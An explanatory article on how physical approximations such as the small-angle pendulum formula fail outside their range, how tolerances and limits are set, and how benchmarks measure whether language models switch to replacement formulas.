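# How well language models notice when an approximation no longer holds

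## What it means for an approximation to stop holding

An approximation is a formula that gives up some accuracy to be easier to use. Most formulas that students learn in physics and engineering are approximations, as are many in finance. They hold only within limits, such as small angles, slow flow or small changes in interest rates, and give wrong numbers outside them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do many calculations with these formulas. When a model uses one outside its limits, the wrong result looks much like a correct one.

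The standard formula for a problem is the familiar approximate one. A formula's regime is the range of conditions in which it is accurate enough. A problem is in-regime if the standard formula holds for it and out-of-regime if not. Solving an out-of-regime problem requires a different formula, called the replacement formula.

### The pendulum

People simplify formulas mostly because the full equation is too hard to solve by hand. Take a weight on a light rod of length L. Gravity pulls it back towards its lowest point with a force proportional to the sine of its angle φ from the vertical, which gives the equation of motion

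$$\varphi'' + \frac{g}{L}\sin\varphi = 0$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ″ is the rate at which the angular speed changes. As Cook (2026) explains in *How nonlinearity affects a pendulum*, students in a first physics course do not have the mathematics to solve this. For small angles, though, sin φ is almost equal to φ itself, provided that φ is in radians (one radian is about 57°). Replacing sin φ with φ gives an equation that first-year students can solve, and the period, the time for one full swing there and back, comes out as

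$$T_0 = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

The formula gives a period of 2.01 seconds for a pendulum one metre long. It contains no angle, so it gives wide and narrow swings the same period. According to one story, Galileo reached that conclusion in the cathedral at Pisa by timing a swinging chandelier against his pulse. *The Not-so-simple Pendulum* (2014) points out that with a more precise measurement he would have found that wider swings take longer.

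How much longer follows from the conservation of energy, in a derivation set out by Lima and Arun in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*. The height through which the weight has fallen fixes its speed at every angle. Dividing each small step of the arc by the speed there gives the time for that step, and adding up the steps from the largest angle to the bottom gives a quarter of the period. After a change of variable the result is

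$$T = 4\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{du}{\sqrt{1-k^2\sin^2 u}}, \qquad k=\sin(\theta/2)$$

where θ is the amplitude, the largest angle the pendulum reaches. No combination of elementary functions equals this integral. That is why, according to Lima and Arun, almost all introductory textbooks and lab manuals treat only small swings. A computer has no trouble with it, and for moderate angles neither does a person with a pencil, because the integral expands into a series that begins

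$$T = T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16} + \dots\right)$$

with θ in radians. The second term goes back to Bernoulli in 1749. The standard formula keeps the 1 and drops the rest, which makes θ²/16 the first neglected term. Its size is an estimate of the error, and anyone can compute it without knowing the true period. At 10° the amplitude is 0.175 radians and the term comes to 0.0019, so the true period should be about 0.19% longer than the standard formula gives. It is. At 90° the term is 0.154, and the true period is 18% longer.

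| Amplitude | θ in radians | First neglected term, θ²/16 | True period exceeds T₀ by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.175 | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 30° | 0.524 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 45° | 0.785 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 60° | 1.047 | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| 90° | 1.571 | 15.4% | 18.0% |

The true values from 30° upwards come from Gatland (2007), in *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum*. The estimate falls behind at large angles, because when the first neglected term is large the later ones start to matter too. All of them are positive, so the estimate always errs on the low side. Still, a solver who gets 15% at 90° has ample reason to stop trusting 2.01 seconds, even without a better number to hand. (One trap for anyone comparing sources: Lima and Arun put the error at 90° at 15.3%. They divide by the true period where the table divides by T₀, and the near match with 15.4% is a coincidence.)

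### Valid within a tolerance

The error in the standard pendulum formula grows smoothly from zero as the angle increases, with no sudden change at 10° or any other angle in the table. The formula is valid if its error is smaller than some tolerance, the largest error we will accept. Without a tolerance, "valid" has no definite meaning. Cook remarks that an instructor who has to name a limit for "small" could make one up on the spot, such as "less than 10 degrees", though the question has no simple answer.

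Setting θ²/16 equal to a tolerance ε gives the angle at which the approximation stops holding, θ = 4√ε in radians. This limit is 7° for an error of 0.1% and 16° for 0.5%, as Lima and Arun also report, and about 23° for 1%. A pendulum that starts from 20° is therefore an in-regime problem at a tolerance of 1% and an out-of-regime problem at 0.5%.

The largest angle at which the small-angle approximation is acceptable depends on the use. *Oscillatory Motion and Waves*, a textbook chapter on the University of Central Florida's site, specifies an angle below about 0.5° in a problem that gives length and period to five digits, but allows anything under 10° in a home experiment with string and a metal nut. According to *The AGM Simple Pendulum* (2012), a grandfather clock that swings 5° to either side would lose four to eight minutes a week if its owner set the pendulum's length by the standard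 formula. The error in each swing is about 0.05%, which hardly anyone would notice with a stopwatch. The limit also depends on what is being predicted, since a formula can be good enough for the period but useless for the position of the weight. *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) calculates that at 45°, the approximate pendulum is half a swing out of step with the real one after about 13 oscillations.

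The amplitude θ is the pendulum's control parameter, the number that determines whether the standard formula holds. Control parameters are usually ratios without units, because a quantity is only small compared with something else. An angle in radians is such a ratio, the length of the arc divided by the length of the rod. For air flowing past a wing, the ratio is the Mach number M, the speed of the flow divided by the speed of sound. NASA's *Role of the Mach Number* gives the relation between speed and density: a given percentage change in the air's speed changes its density by M² times that percentage. At M = 0.1, a 10% change in speed changes the density by 0.1%, so an engineer can treat the air as incompressible. At M = 0.8, the same change in speed changes the density by 6.4%. In quantum physics, perturbation theory starts from a system that physicists can solve exactly and adds a disturbance,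 which must be small compared with the gaps between the system's energy levels.

A replacement formula may itself be an approximation, with a wider but still limited range. One popular choice for the pendulum, T₀/√cos(θ/2), is off by more than 0.1% from 57° upwards. A formula can also stop holding abruptly. If the weight hangs from a string and starts above 90°, the string goes slack and the weight leaves its circular path soon after release, so even the exact integral no longer describes the motion.

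### Five separate abilities

Suppose a user asks a model for the period of a one-metre pendulum, on a rigid light rod, that starts from rest at 90°. The standard formula gives 2.01 seconds and the correct answer is 2.37. There are five things the model may or may not do:

1. Know the limit. Asked about the formula in general, it can state that the formula needs a small amplitude.
2. Compare the case with the limit. It takes the 90° in the question, sets it against that requirement and finds it too large.
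3. State the assumption. It writes in its answer that the result rests on the small-angle approximation.
4. Change method. It computes the period from the integral, the series or some other replacement formula.
5. Flag the problem. It warns the user that the standard formula does not apply to this pendulum.

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, group several of these under the single skill of making justified physical approximations, which covers choosing the level of approximation, stating assumptions and understanding the domain of validity. These abilities tend to come together in a good physicist, but they may not in a model, whose answer to the pendulum question could easily show some and lack the others.

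A model might state the small-angle condition correctly when asked and still answer 2.01 seconds for this pendulum, because nothing in the question prompted it to check the angle against the condition. Another might write "assuming small oscillations" and then give the same answer. That assumption is false here, and if the model attaches the phrase to every pendulum answer, the user can't tell from it whether the formula applies to this one. A third might write that 90° is far too large for the standard formula and then use the formula anyway, perhaps because the model cannot produce a replacement.

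A right answer also may not show whether the model noticed that the approximation had stopped holding. A model that replies only "2.37 seconds" has switched methods without saying so. The number may be all the user wanted, but a user who plans to put the standard formula into a spreadsheet for twenty other pendulums needs the warning more. It is also possible that the model evaluates the full integral for every pendulum, in which case it will be right at 2° and at 90° without ever checking where the standard formula stops holding. Conversely, a model might flag the problem and explain that the true period must be longer than 2.01 seconds, but say that it cannot work out by how much. A strict marking scheme would fail that answer, even though the answer would not mislead anyone.

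*Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model that fails to recognise that the regime has changed and one that recognises the change but cannot generate the formula it needs. Both failures can produce the same answer, such as 2.01 seconds, so the final answer alone does not show which occurred. This is probably the most useful distinction for anyone repairing a model, because the first model needs to check the regime and the second needs the formula.

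### Why the error is hard to see

Checking units, the first defence students learn against a wrong formula, cannot show that the standard pendulum formula has stopped holding. *An Approximate Expression for the Large Angle Period of a Simple Pendulum* shows by dimensional analysis that the true period must be T₀ multiplied by some function of the amplitude. That function is a pure number, so the answer comes out in seconds whether its value is 1, as in the standard formula, or 1.18, or 50.

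The size of the answer does not show that the approximation has failed, either. Both 2.01 and 2.37 seconds are believable periods for a metre-long pendulum. At 30°, the standard and true periods differ by about 0.035 seconds, well below human reaction time of about 0.2 seconds, so timing a single swing with a stopwatch would not reveal the difference. Ran and colleagues say that in scientific computing generally, a calculation can give a plausible number in consistent units, and even run without error as code, while relying on the wrong physical relationship.

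The limit of the standard pendulum formula is also easy to miss because the starting angle does not appear in it. A solver can pick out L and g from the question and finish without using the one number that decides whether the method is valid. The formula gives 2.01 seconds for a start at either 1° or 179°, although the true period is nearly eight seconds at 179° and grows without bound as the angle approaches 180°. Readers may even mistake a simple approximation for an exact result, a worry Gatland raises about T₀/√cos(θ/2) because it is so compact.

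A check on the control parameter or on the neglected terms does expose the error, and it does not require the exact answer. Gatland gives lower and upper bounds on the period that take a minute to compute with a calculator. With x = sin(θ/2), the lower bound is T₀(1 + x²/4 + 9x⁴/64), and the upper bound is the same except that the last term is divided by 1 − x². At 90° the bounds are 1.160T₀ and 1.195T₀. The standard formula gives T₀, which is below the lower bound, so a solver who knows only the bounds can reject it.

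### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's internal settings so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) puts the total for Qwen3, a family of openly available models from China, at 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If introductory textbooks mostly stop at small angles, the standard pendulum formula presumably appears in the training text far more often than any replacement for larger angles.

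In the next stage, called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen problems with good answers, often with the reasoning written out. The model learns to produce answers of the same kind.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An answer reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is right, so "2.37 seconds" receives the same score with or without a warning.

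Many models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They do this when thinking is on and are supposed to answer directly when it is off. In Qwen3, turning thinking off places an empty reasoning block before the answer, and the model continues from there (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that models with such a switch still show some reasoning behaviour when thinking is off. Some of the newest models don't let users turn thinking off. On Claude Fable 5.2, a request to disable thinking returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The model decides when and how much to think, and the user can only turn the effort up or down.

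## Setting the limit: which quantity, what tolerance, what proof

Whether the standard formula holds for a pendulum released from 20° depends on the tolerance, so someone has to choose one before marking a model's answer. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) proposes writing down this and all other such choices in a "validity record" for each approximation, and provides completed records for two small physical systems with exact solutions.

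### The choices behind a limit

Their first system is a weight on a spring with a strong damper, rather like the arm of a door closer. The weight has mass m, the spring has stiffness k, and the damper resists motion with a force equal to γ times the speed. Someone pulls the weight aside, holds it still and lets go. If the starting displacement counts as 1 and time τ runs in units of γ/k, the motion obeys

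$$\varepsilon x'' + x' + x = 0,\qquad x(0)=1,\quad x'(0)=0,\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{mk}{\gamma^2}$$

The first term represents the weight's inertia. With strong damping ε is small, and the usual simplification is to drop that term. This leaves x′ = −x, whose solution x = e^(−τ) is the standard formula for this problem. To say where it fails, a test builder has to fix five things:

1. The fuller model that supplies the true answer. Here it is the equation with inertia kept.
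2. The quantity wanted, such as the displacement or the velocity.
3. The tolerance, and how to measure the error. Nee and colleagues allow 0.05, as a fraction of the starting displacement.
4. The control parameter. Here it is ε, which compares the time the weight needs to get up to speed (m/γ) with the time it needs to creep back (γ/k).
5. The range of conditions, including the stretch of time that counts. Here τ runs from 0 to 8.

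The way the error is measured is easy to overlook, but it can decide whether a formula passes. At ε = 0.05 the standard formula is never off by more than 0.040, so it passes. Yet at τ = 8 it gives a displacement 47% too large. Few people would care, because the weight is by then within 0.04% of its resting place, but a marker who divided the error by the current displacement would fail the formula.

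### Exact solution, next term or proven bound

With those choices made, there are three ways to find the limit, and the oscillator is simple enough to try them all.

The most direct way to set the limit is to compare the standard formula with the exact solution. Nee and colleagues searched for the ε at which the largest displacement error reaches 0.05 and found 0.065. Every smaller ε passes, and every larger one in their range fails. This method needs an exact solution or a trusted numerical one, which takes a lot of work to produce for many practical problems.

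An easier way to set the limit is to estimate the error from the first neglected term, as with θ²/16 for the pendulum. For the oscillator, once the first moments after release have passed, that term is ε(1 − τ)e^(−τ). It is never larger than ε, so the limit on ε is about 0.05. This estimate needs only a line of algebra and no exact solution, but it is not a guarantee, because the later terms may matter too.

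The third way is to prove an upper bound on the error. Substituting e^(−τ) into the full equation leaves a remainder of εe^(−τ) instead of zero. The formula also gives an initial velocity of −1, although the weight starts at rest. Nee and colleagues prove that these two faults together shift the displacement by at most ε(1 + M), where M, which they calculate from ε, lies between about 0.7 and 1. The bound stays under 0.05 up to ε = 0.026. It is cautious because it adds the largest possible effect of each fault, although the two partly cancel.

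| Method | Limit on ε at tolerance 0.05 | Can it prove the formula holds? | Can it prove the formula fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.065 | Yes | Yes |
| First neglected term | about 0.05 | No, it only estimates | No, it only estimates |
| Proven upper bound on the error | 0.026 | Yes | No |

The last cell of the table matters most for an answer key. For ε between 0.026 and 0.065, the formula is accurate enough, but the bound doesn't show it. At ε = 0.05, the bound allows an error of 0.095, but the real error is 0.040. A key based on the bound alone would mark this case as out-of-regime and penalise a model that correctly accepted the formula. Proving that a formula fails requires the exact answer or a lower bound on the error, such as one derived from Gatland's lower bound on the pendulum's period.

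Setting the limit at ε = 1/4 would also be a mistake, because the displacement error there is already about 0.14, nearly three times the tolerance. A test builder might choose that value because the weight visibly overshoots and oscillates above it, but the formula becomes inaccurate well below it.

### Why the early velocity is always wrong

All these limits are for displacement. No such limit exists for velocity counted from the moment of release, since the error is at least 1 for every positive ε, as Nee and colleagues show.

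The full equation needs two initial conditions, position and velocity, while x′ = −x needs only the position and determines the velocity from it. At position 1, it gives a velocity of −1, but the real weight starts at rest, so the two velocities differ by exactly 1 at τ = 0. A lighter weight gets up to speed sooner, in a time of roughly ε, but the speed it has to reach is still about 1. Making ε smaller therefore shortens the disagreement in velocity without reducing its size. The error in displacement does shrink, because a velocity error of about 1 that lasts for a time of about ε changes the displacement by only about ε.

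Whether the approximation holds also depends on which stretch of time counts. At ε = 0.03, the velocity error relative to the exact solution is 1 at release but stays below 0.05 from τ = 0.1 onwards. A question about how fast the weight is moving "shortly after release" is therefore a bad test item unless it gives a time.

There is a replacement formula that brings back the brief start-up:

$$x \approx (1+\varepsilon)e^{-(1+\varepsilon)\tau} - \varepsilon e^{-\tau/\varepsilon}$$

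It raises the displacement limit from 0.065 to 0.164, with a proven limit of 0.101. It also makes the velocity usable from the start, with a guarantee up to ε = 0.016.

### An energy and its response

The second system has no start-up phase, but the limit still depends on the quantity. The system is the Hubbard dimer, in which two electrons share two neighbouring sites. The energy t describes how readily an electron hops between the sites, and U is the extra energy when both electrons are on the same site. The control parameter is |t|/U. When it is small, the energy gap between the states with opposed and aligned spins is close to 4t²/U.

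Nee and colleagues find that this formula gives the gap to within 5% up to |t|/U = 0.115. They also examine how the gap responds to stronger hopping. According to the formula, the gap grows as t², so 1% more hopping means about 2% more gap. The true power falls from 2 towards 1 as hopping increases, and is already 0.05 below 2 at |t|/U = 0.082. At 0.1, the formula is therefore within tolerance for calculating the gap (3.9% off), but not for predicting how the gap changes if the sites are squeezed closer together (the power is off by 0.072).

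In this example, adding the first neglected term, −16t⁴/U³, improves the standard formula when hopping is weak but can make it worse when hopping is stronger. For |t|/U between 0.3 and 1, the longer formula has a median error of about 130%, compared with 70% for the standard one, and it gives a negative gap when |t|/U is above 0.5. A model that notices the standard formula has failed and adds the next term can therefore make its answer less accurate.

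### A rule of thumb: the Biot number

Most working formulas come with a rule of thumb instead of a record like this. When a hot part goes into cooler air or liquid, engineers often treat it as having one temperature throughout, which turns a difficult calculation into a simple exponential decay. They check that this is reasonable with the Biot number,

$$\mathrm{Bi} = \frac{hV}{kA}$$

where V is the part's volume, A its surface area, k how well the material conducts heat, and h how readily heat passes from the surface into the fluid. The Biot number compares the resistance heat meets inside the part with the resistance it meets at the surface. If it is small, temperature differences inside the part even out much faster than the part cools. Some textbooks put the limit at 0.1, typically softened with a word like "usually".

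The rule gives a control parameter and a limit but no tolerance. *Certified Lumped Approximations for the Conduction Dunking Problem* (Kaneko, Le Bris and Patera, 2024) shows that, for small Biot numbers and a fixed, uniform h, the largest error in the part's average temperature is about φBi/2.718 times the initial temperature difference between part and fluid. For a part made of one material, φ depends only on its shape. It is 0.6 for a sphere and 1 for a rectangular block of any proportions, so at Bi = 0.1 the errors are about 2% and 4%. For compact shapes, the rule therefore implies a tolerance of a few per cent, which seems reasonable for a quick estimate.

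For some other shapes, φ is very large. Kaneko and colleagues calculate 161 for a long wedge whose cross-section is a right triangle with sides in the ratio 16 to 1, and 216 for a block with a long thin fin. The fin cools almost at once and then gives off little heat because it is hardly warmer than the fluid. The simple formula treats the fin's whole surface as if it were as hot as the block, so it overestimates how fast the block cools. The fin's large surface also makes V/A small, which lowers the Biot number and makes the formula seem safer to use than it is.

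For the wedge, Kaneko and colleagues compare the true error, from a detailed numerical solution, with the estimate φBi/2.718 and with a proven upper bound:

| Biot number | True error | Estimate from the leading term | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000015 | 0.09% | 0.09% | 2.5% |
| 0.00015 | 0.81% | 0.90% | 7.8% |
| 0.00076 | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.0015 | 4.3% | 9.0% | 24.7% |
| 0.015 | 7.5% | 90% | 78% |

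In the last row, the wedge's Biot number is less than a sixth of the textbook limit, but the formula is still off by 7.5%. For a sphere with the same Biot number, it would be off by about 0.3%. The leading-term estimate of the wedge's error is no longer useful here, because it is twelve times the true error. At a tolerance of 5%, the proven bound gives a limit for the wedge near 0.00006 and the leading term gives one near 0.0008, while the true limit is between 0.0015 and 0.003. Each method is used correctly, but the limits differ by a factor of 25 or more.

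The rule can also fail because it takes h as a fixed number, when h depends on the flow around the part and that flow needs time to settle. Guo, Kaneko and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Modeling and Error Estimation for the Thermal Dunking Problem*, therefore used a model that simulates the fluid and the solid together as their reference. They placed a cylinder in a cross-flow and varied the fluid's heat capacity per unit volume relative to the solid's. As that ratio rose from 0.0033 to 1, the Biot number stayed between 0.016 and 0.018, but the error from treating h as steady grew from 0.5% to 14%.

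The ratio is far below 0.01 for metal in air but around 1 for metal in water, so this is an ordinary case. Guo and colleagues write that the rule has no rigorous justification and can be "very misleading". They also report that it works for the same cylinder at a ratio of 0.013, where all the errors add up to less than 2%.

These results make it hard to grade a model that computes Bi = 0.015 for the wedge, cites the limit of 0.1 and uses the simple formula. The model has done what the textbook asks, so I would not count this as a failure to check, even though the answer is 7.5% wrong. A test of whether models check at all should use spheres and blocks, where the rule works, and leave wedges and fins for a separate, harder test of whether models know the rule's limits.

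### Keeping test items away from the limit

Nee and colleagues have turned their examples, along with two others about causation and measurement, into 256 tasks for language models, covering 128 systems in two equivalent versions each. The paper reports no results from any language model, so it doesn't yet show how models answer these questions. The oscillator tasks ask separately whether the displacement formula is accurate enough and whether the bound guarantees it. In 16 of them, the formula is accurate enough but the bound doesn't guarantee it. In 22 of the electron tasks, the approximation is accurate enough for the gap but not for the response.

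Some tasks may lie as little as 0.1% from a limit. They still have a definite answer, because the authors fix the quantity, the tolerance and the length of time in advance. But the scoring accepts numerical answers within about 1%, so a model could calculate ε 0.5% too high, get full credit for the number and still put the task on the wrong side of the limit. Its verdict would then be wrong because of a small arithmetic error, although the task was meant to test whether the model checks the formula's range at all.

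Questions from ordinary users are a bigger problem because they rarely state a tolerance. Near the limit, both "valid" and "invalid" are then defensible, so an answer key that accepts only one partly measures whether the model guessed the marker's tolerance. Test items should have the same correct answer at any reasonable tolerance. For the oscillator's displacement, moving the tolerance from 1% to 10% moves the limit from about 0.011 to about 0.16. Throughout that range of tolerances, an item at ε = 0.005 is in-regime, even by the conservative proven bound, and an item at ε = 0.2 is out-of-regime. Values between these two don't belong in a test of noticing. The question must also specify displacement, since the approximation for the velocity at release is just as wrong at 0.005 as at 0.2.

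The same approach works wherever the test builder can calculate the limit. For instance, the builder can set the load on a structure at a known distance from collapse, or keep a minimum margin on both sides of the limit when writing matched pairs of problems. Cases close to the limit can still be useful if the model is asked how large the error is instead of whether the approximation holds. "How far off is the standard formula here?" has one right answer on either side of the limit, once the quantity and the measure of error are fixed.

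## Testing a model on both sides of the limit

Ran and colleagues have done the most direct test so far of whether models adapt when a problem crosses such a limit. For each of 72 physical relationships, which they call mechanisms, they wrote matched problems on either side of the limit. The relationships come from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields such as hydrology and oceanography.

Matching each out-of-regime problem with a nearly identical in-regime one makes the out-of-regime score easier to interpret. A model that solves 40% of out-of-regime problems may be failing to notice that the approximation no longer holds, or it may just be weak at atmospheric science. If it solves 90% of the matching in-regime problems, general weakness is unlikely to explain the lower score.

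### Four versions of each problem

For every mechanism, one author checked the standard formula, its limit and the replacement formula by hand against a textbook or research paper, and a second author repeated the check independently. A template then fills in the numbers and produces four versions of the problem. For the warming effect of carbon dioxide, they might read like this:

| Version | Carbon dioxide example | What the model must do unaided |
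|---|---|---|
| In-regime | Find the effect of a rise from 280 to 290 parts per million (ppm) | Recall a formula and use it |
| Out-of-regime | The same question for a rise from 280 to 560 ppm | Notice the limit, recall the replacement formula and use it |
| Warned | The out-of-regime text, plus a sentence saying that the standard treatment does not hold | Recall the replacement formula and use it |
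| Formula given | The out-of-regime text, plus a sentence stating the replacement formula | Use the formula |

Ran and colleagues accepted a template only if the standard and replacement formulas agreed within 2% in-regime and differed by at least 15% out-of-regime. They count an answer as right if it is within 5% of the correct value. The standard formula's answer therefore always counts as right in-regime and wrong out-of-regime, and no problem is close enough to the limit for the choice of tolerance to matter. Every version contains all the quantities the replacement formula needs, but the out-of-regime and warned versions never name that formula. With 20 sets of numbers per mechanism, the test has 5,760 problems.

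The model answers by writing a short program, and the testers run it and mark the output. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five times. Using code removes most of the arithmetic slips that could be mistaken for a failure to check the regime. The method comes from *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, for which Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) built AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. They found that the format made little difference for models able to write working code, which scored within about 3 points of their own results in prose.

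Marking a program's output measures only whether a model changes method, the fourth of the five abilities it might show on the pendulum question. Full marks therefore do not show that the model noticed the limit.

### The carbon dioxide case

Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, that results from something like an increase in a greenhouse gas. For carbon dioxide, the standard formula in the test multiplies the rise in concentration by a fixed slope S, and the replacement formula is logarithmic:

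$$\Delta F_{\text{linear}} = S\,(C - C_0), \qquad \Delta F_{\log} = S\,C_0\,\ln\frac{C}{C_0}$$

Here C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. The logarithm appears because each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds slightly less forcing than the one before. At C₀ = 280 ppm, roughly the level before industrialisation, S times C₀ is 5.35 W/m². According to *Forcings for Doubling CO2* (2025), that figure goes back to a 1998 paper by Myhre and colleagues, and recent reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have revised it. The revision makes no difference to where the linear formula fails. If x is the rise as a fraction of C₀, then

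$$\frac{\Delta F_{\text{linear}}}{\Delta F_{\log}} = \frac{x}{\ln(1+x)} \approx 1 + \frac{x}{2}$$

and the 5.35 cancels. The control parameter is x, and x/2 is the relative size of the first neglected term, just as θ²/16 was for the pendulum. An error of 2% therefore corresponds to a rise of about 4%.

| Rise from 280 ppm | New level (ppm) | Linear (W/m²) | Logarithmic (W/m²) | Linear too high by |
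|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 291 | 0.214 | 0.210 | 2% |
| 10% | 308 | 0.535 | 0.510 | 5% |
| 32% | 370 | 1.71 | 1.49 | 15% |
| 52% | 426 | 2.78 | 2.24 | 24% |
| 100% | 560 | 5.35 | 3.71 | 44% |

In-regime problems can use only rises below about 4%, and out-of-regime problems need rises of about 32% or more. The linear formula's error reaches the 5% marking tolerance at a rise of about 10%, between these ranges. The fourth row is close to the present concentration, which has reached 425.6 ppm according to Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026). Calculating today's forcing from the pre-industrial level with the linear formula is therefore far out of regime.

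The logarithmic law is basic climate science, yet three small models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B) solved none of the out-of-regime carbon dioxide problems, even with 64 attempts at each. The wording may be partly responsible, because when a problem gives a slope in watts per square metre per ppm and a rise in ppm, multiplying the two seems like the obvious step.

Three other mechanisms give an idea of the range, with the two answers for one out-of-regime problem each:

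| Standard formula | What breaks it | Standard answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stokes' law for how fast a tiny particle settles through air | The particle is about as small as the distance an air molecule travels between collisions | 4.16 µm/s | 7.16 µm/s |
| Snowmelt equals the heat supplied divided by the heat needed to melt snow | The snow starts below 0 °C, so some of the heat only warms it | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |
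| The width of a spectral line is proportional to pressure | At low pressure, the random motion of the molecules sets the width | 0.415 MHz | 18.0 MHz |

The snow problem differs slightly from the others because it requires only recognising that cold snow has to warm up before it melts, not an advanced formula. The test therefore covers forgotten steps as well as approximations with a small parameter.

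### How much accuracy the models lost

Ran and colleagues tested nine open models, meaning models that anyone can download, from five families. Seven ran with thinking off and again with thinking on, and the two Ministral models ran only with it off, which makes 16 configurations. In every one, accuracy was lower on out-of-regime problems than on the matching in-regime ones. The losses range from 13 to 57 percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

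| Model | Points lost, thinking off | Points lost, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 57.1 (45.6 to 68.5) | 54.0 (42.3 to 65.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.9 (16.4 to 40.5) | 12.8 (3.9 to 23.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 (20.9 to 41.8) | 53.1 (39.8 to 66.3) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.2 (26.2 to 50.6) | 40.6 (28.5 to 53.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.5 (17.7 to 40.4) | 21.8 (12.2 to 32.8) |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 30.2 (18.4 to 42.9) | 32.2 (22.5 to 42.6) |
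| Granite 4.2 30B | 40.3 (29.9 to 50.6) | 35.1 (24.6 to 46.5) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 45.8 (35.7 to 55.6) | not run |
| Ministral 3 14B | 43.9 (33.1 to 55.2) | not run |

The intervals are wide for a test with thousands of problems because the statistics treat groups of related mechanisms as the independent units, and there are only about 30 groups. Twenty versions of the carbon dioxide question with different numbers provide little more information than one. Anyone building a similar test will learn more by adding mechanisms than by adding more versions of the same question.

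Larger models also lost accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), lost 27.6 points (interval 15.5 to 40.3) with thinking off. On a nearly identical set of 70 mechanisms, also with thinking off, GPT-5.5 lost 12 points, GPT-5.4 lost 20 and MiniMax-M3 lost 32. These last three figures have no intervals.

Measuring these losses in percentage points understates the problem for models with low in-regime scores, because they have fewer points to lose. GPT-5.5 solved over 99% of the in-regime problems and 87% of the out-of-regime ones, so its score fell by about an eighth. MiniMax-M3's score fell by more than half, from 59% to 27%.

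Many of the wrong answers were standard-formula errors. Between 32% and 69% of the wrong out-of-regime answers from the open configurations, and 46% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash, were within 2% of the standard formula's result, which is unlikely to be chance. The other wrong answers matched neither the standard formula nor its replacement, and could come from misremembering the replacement or from a bug in the program. The accuracy gap therefore overstates how often a model kept using the standard formula.

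Ran and colleagues used traps, which are textbook problems with one condition changed so that the usual method no longer applies, to see how much harm a standard-formula error can do. In 280 traps, the usual method's answer was off by a median of 55% (50 to 65), and in about half of them it differed from the correct answer by a factor of two or more. These are the errors a solver would make by always using the usual method on problems designed to make it fail, so they don't measure how wrong models are in ordinary use.

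### What a warning adds, and what a formula adds

Telling models in one sentence that the standard treatment fails restored only 0.7 to 8.4 points of the lost accuracy, which suggests that failing to notice the limit was not their main problem. Stating the replacement formula closed most of the gap, and accuracy in every open configuration then lay between 8 points below and 14 points above the in-regime level.

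A model can score higher when given the formula than on the in-regime problem because the in-regime problem still requires it to recall a formula, which the smaller models often failed to do. Ran and colleagues had decided in advance to call the two scores equal only if the interval for their difference lay entirely within 10 points of zero. Only 6 of the 16 configurations met this strict standard, so the results support saying "most of the gap" but not "all of the gap".

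The comparison suggests that, for these models, the bigger obstacle is producing the replacement formula. It doesn't show that the models lack the formula altogether. A model may have learned the logarithmic law in training and still fail to produce it in answer to this particular question, and Ran and colleagues are careful to leave both possibilities open. The warning is also vague. It says that the standard treatment fails without saying which quantity is too large, so a more specific warning might help more. (The same study also asked models directly whether the standard formula held, and found that a correct verdict often did not change the answer.)

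The two extra versions require only one added sentence each, and they help a tester distinguish a model that missed the limit from one that could not produce the formula. A model that missed the limit should succeed once it is given the warning. If a model fails even with the formula, the error is in its calculation or code, and its out-of-regime score is little evidence of how well it notices the limit.

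### The mechanisms that defeated every open model

The same mechanisms tripped up most models. Which mechanism a problem tested accounted for 44% of the variation in out-of-regime accuracy, while the subfield had no detectable effect. In seven mechanisms, every open configuration that could solve the in-regime version failed the out-of-regime version at least half the time:

- Methane's forcing grows with the square root of its concentration.
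- The pressure of water vapour in saturated air grows exponentially with temperature, so extending a straight line to a much warmer temperature gives too little (33.5 hPa instead of 42.5 in one problem).
- A falling raindrop evaporates faster than a still one because air flows past it.
- A flat ice crystal collects water vapour at a different rate from a sphere.
- The width of a spectral line stops depending on pressure when the pressure is low.
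- A sonic anemometer infers temperature from the speed of sound, which humidity also changes, so its heat measurements need a correction.
- When the sun is near the horizon, the Earth's curvature shortens the path of sunlight through the air.

The flat-atmosphere approximation is easy to check. When the sun is 3° above the horizon, it gives a path through the atmosphere of 1/cos(87°) = 19.1 times the vertical thickness, while the real path is about 15 times. An instrument that used this approximation to measure haze from the dimming of sunlight would divide by too long a path and report 21% too little haze.

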